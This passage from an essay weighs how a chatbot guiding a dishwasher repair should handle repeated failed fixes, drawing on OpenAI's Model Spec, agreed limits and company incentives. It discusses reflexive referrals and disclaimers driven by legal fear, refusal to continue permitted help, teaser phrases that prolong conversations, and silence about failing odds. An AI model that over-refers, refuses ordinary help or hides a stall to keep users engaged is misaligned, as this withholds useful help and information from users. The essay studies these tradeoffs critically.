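The comparison fits repairs poorly, because whether another pump reset will drain the dishwasher is a question of fact, while whether to leave a partner depends largely on what the person values. Withholding a forecast leaves the owner with the same choice and less information, so it doesn't make them any freer.

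A lawsuit involves both kinds of question. In a case like Graciela Dela Torre's, an assistant could be blunt about the chance that a judge would reopen a settled claim, and let her decide whether a very small chance was worth an evening's work. Discouraging somebody from filing motions isn't paternalism, though, when an opponent has to pay to answer them, because the opponent's costs matter too.

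The rest of the objection is mostly about nagging. Once an owner has heard the odds and decided to continue, repeating the same warning after each attempt would show little respect for that choice. The assistant should raise the subject again only if something has changed, such as another failure that makes success much less likely or a next step that could damage the machine.

### A limit agreed at the start

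The Model Spec already includes a procedure for agreeing on limits, although OpenAI wrote it for agents that act on a user's behalf. Before such an agent starts, it and the user agree on what it may do, including how much time and money it may spend. In one example, an assistant booking a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. Every agreement must include a timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until the user approves a new agreement.

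The limit suggested earlier, on how many fixes to try before calling a technician, would work in much the same way. If the owner says three, a reminder after the third failure applies the owner's own judgment, which answers most of the charge of paternalism. That judgment is also worth having because the owner makes it before starting, with no time or money already spent to sway it.

People who set a limit in advance know less than they will later. The limit may stop them just before the attempt most likely to work, so they need to be able to lift it. The Model Spec allows this, since a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. An agreed limit can therefore only make users decide again, ideally after the assistant asks what they have learned since setting it. Ruling out two of the three parts likely to be faulty is a good reason to continue, but thinking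 of another way to word the question usually isn't.

People may not set a limit unless prompted, as happened on the gambling websites, so the assistant would probably have to suggest one. That is still a little paternalistic, because many owners would accept whatever number it proposed. But it's easier to disagree with a suggestion before starting than after an hour of failed repairs. The other objections remain, because the assistant can still be wrong about the odds and the owner can still have picked a bad number.

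### Who gains when the user carries on

Critics of AI companies often assume that longer conversations are good for business. There is some evidence about what companies pay attention to, but the argument about stalls is mostly inference.

OpenAI says it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that users it has helped will "subscribe for the long haul." Return visits are a better measure than minutes, but they can also increase when the product fails to help. Someone who comes back every evening for a week because the dishwasher still won't drain would look the same in this measure as a satisfied user.

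The company also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." In one Model Spec example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer suggests that the free plan may be enough. These statements of intent deserve only limited weight because the company would profit from breaking them.

Changes to the product are better evidence. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "I can tell you these three things that…", according to the release notes. Similar suggestions had kept one developer working on unnecessary animations. The update shows that ChatGPT often used phrases that could prolong conversations, and that OpenAI was willing to reduce them. It doesn't show whether OpenAI introduced them for commercial reasons or they were a side effect of training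 on what users seemed to like.

It isn't clear that companies profit when users get stuck. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends 50 futile prompts adds to the company's computing bill without paying anything extra. A customer who pays by usage brings in more money, and a free user who uses up the day's allowance on failed fixes may be tempted to upgrade. These points follow from how the pricing works and aren't evidence that any company has deliberately let users stay stuck.

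### Who gains when the user is sent away

Legal risk, however, gives companies a reason to have assistants tell users to stop. The OpenAI document lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. On legal, medical and financial questions, it asks for a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a qualified professional, or both. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, although users can't sue under the law. Brooks and Nippon Life are suing OpenAI over conversations they say should have stopped sooner.

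Nobody seems to have sued because a chatbot told them to see a lawyer they didn't need. This imbalance could make a company much more cautious than its users would want. Suppose that failing to refer a tenant who needs a lawyer costs the company $10,000 in legal risk on average, while a needless referral costs it $1 in goodwill. By the earlier formula, the company would do best to refer anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of needing a lawyer. The threshold for the tenant facing eviction was 2%. Someone asking about a parking ticket has far less to lose, so their threshold would be much higher, but the company's might hardly change.

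These figures are invented, and the written policy is better than they imply. The Model Spec counts it as a violation to answer a question about buying a stock by saying only that the assistant isn't a licensed adviser and listing things to consider. It's also a violation to open a reply to a suicidal user with "I am not a therapist." Fear of lawsuits may still lead to reflexive referrals in practice, but this can only be inferred, since developers' desire to keep users safe could also cause too many referrals.

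An assistant can serve both incentives at once by offering a ninth fix and ending the message with "consider consulting a professional." This keeps the user in the conversation and gives the company something to cite in court, but the user still has no working fix and will probably miss the referral.

### Four policies for one dishwasher

Suppose the owner has reported a third failure, every attempt has targeted the same fault, and the assistant has correctly estimated the odds. It could say nothing about the odds, disclose the lack of progress, recommend stopping, or refuse to continue.

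| Policy | What the owner might read | Who it suits | Who it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | "Next, try resetting the pump" | Someone one attempt away from success | Someone who overrates the advice |
| Disclose | "Three fixes have failed, and the next has about a 10% chance" | Someone with their own reasons to continue | Someone who wants a clear answer |
| Recommend stopping | "I'd call a technician, but I can keep going if you like" | Someone who would otherwise go on for hours | Someone whose fourth attempt would have worked |
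| Refuse | "I won't suggest another fix" | Someone about to do something dangerous | Someone with no technician to call |

The value of a warning depends on how long the owner would have continued without it. An owner who would have made one more attempt and then called the technician saves only about $3 on average by stopping now. Suppose instead that 100 owners would each have made up to five more attempts. The approach is workable for about 24 of them, who would lose about $76 each on average by stopping, while the other 76 would save $75 each. Persuading all 100 to stop would save them about $38 each on average.

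At the third failure, the assistant can't tell which kind of owner it has. Disclosing the odds is a sensible choice at that point because it does a reasonable owner no harm. It also suits owners whose purposes the assistant has missed. If an owner values what they learn from each attempt at $5, the fourth attempt has a net cost of $10, and its expected gain of $11.75 makes it worth trying. The owner can work that out from the odds, whereas a recommendation to stop would mislead them.

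Disclosure may have little effect. In the hotel-booking trial, direct advice worked better than reflective questions. Those decisions were imaginary, so the trial is only an analogy, but it suggests that if an owner carries on after hearing the odds, the assistant should then give a plain recommendation. That recommendation can include a way forward, such as the $8 check that would show whether the approach can work at all.

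Saying nothing is hard to defend once the assistant has noticed the stall. It spares the owner an interruption but leaves out the fact most relevant to what they do next. OpenAI's guidance treats such an omission as dishonest if it is deliberate.

Refusing is the only one of the four policies that takes the decision away from the owner, and it does so badly because the owner can open a different assistant, which won't have seen the three failures and may suggest the same fixes with the same confidence. Refusal makes sense when the next step is dangerous, such as reaching into the machine while it is plugged in, but the assistant can still help with the rest. OpenAI goes further for conversations about mental health, saying that the assistant should never "change or quit the conversation," since the person may have nobody else to talk to that night.
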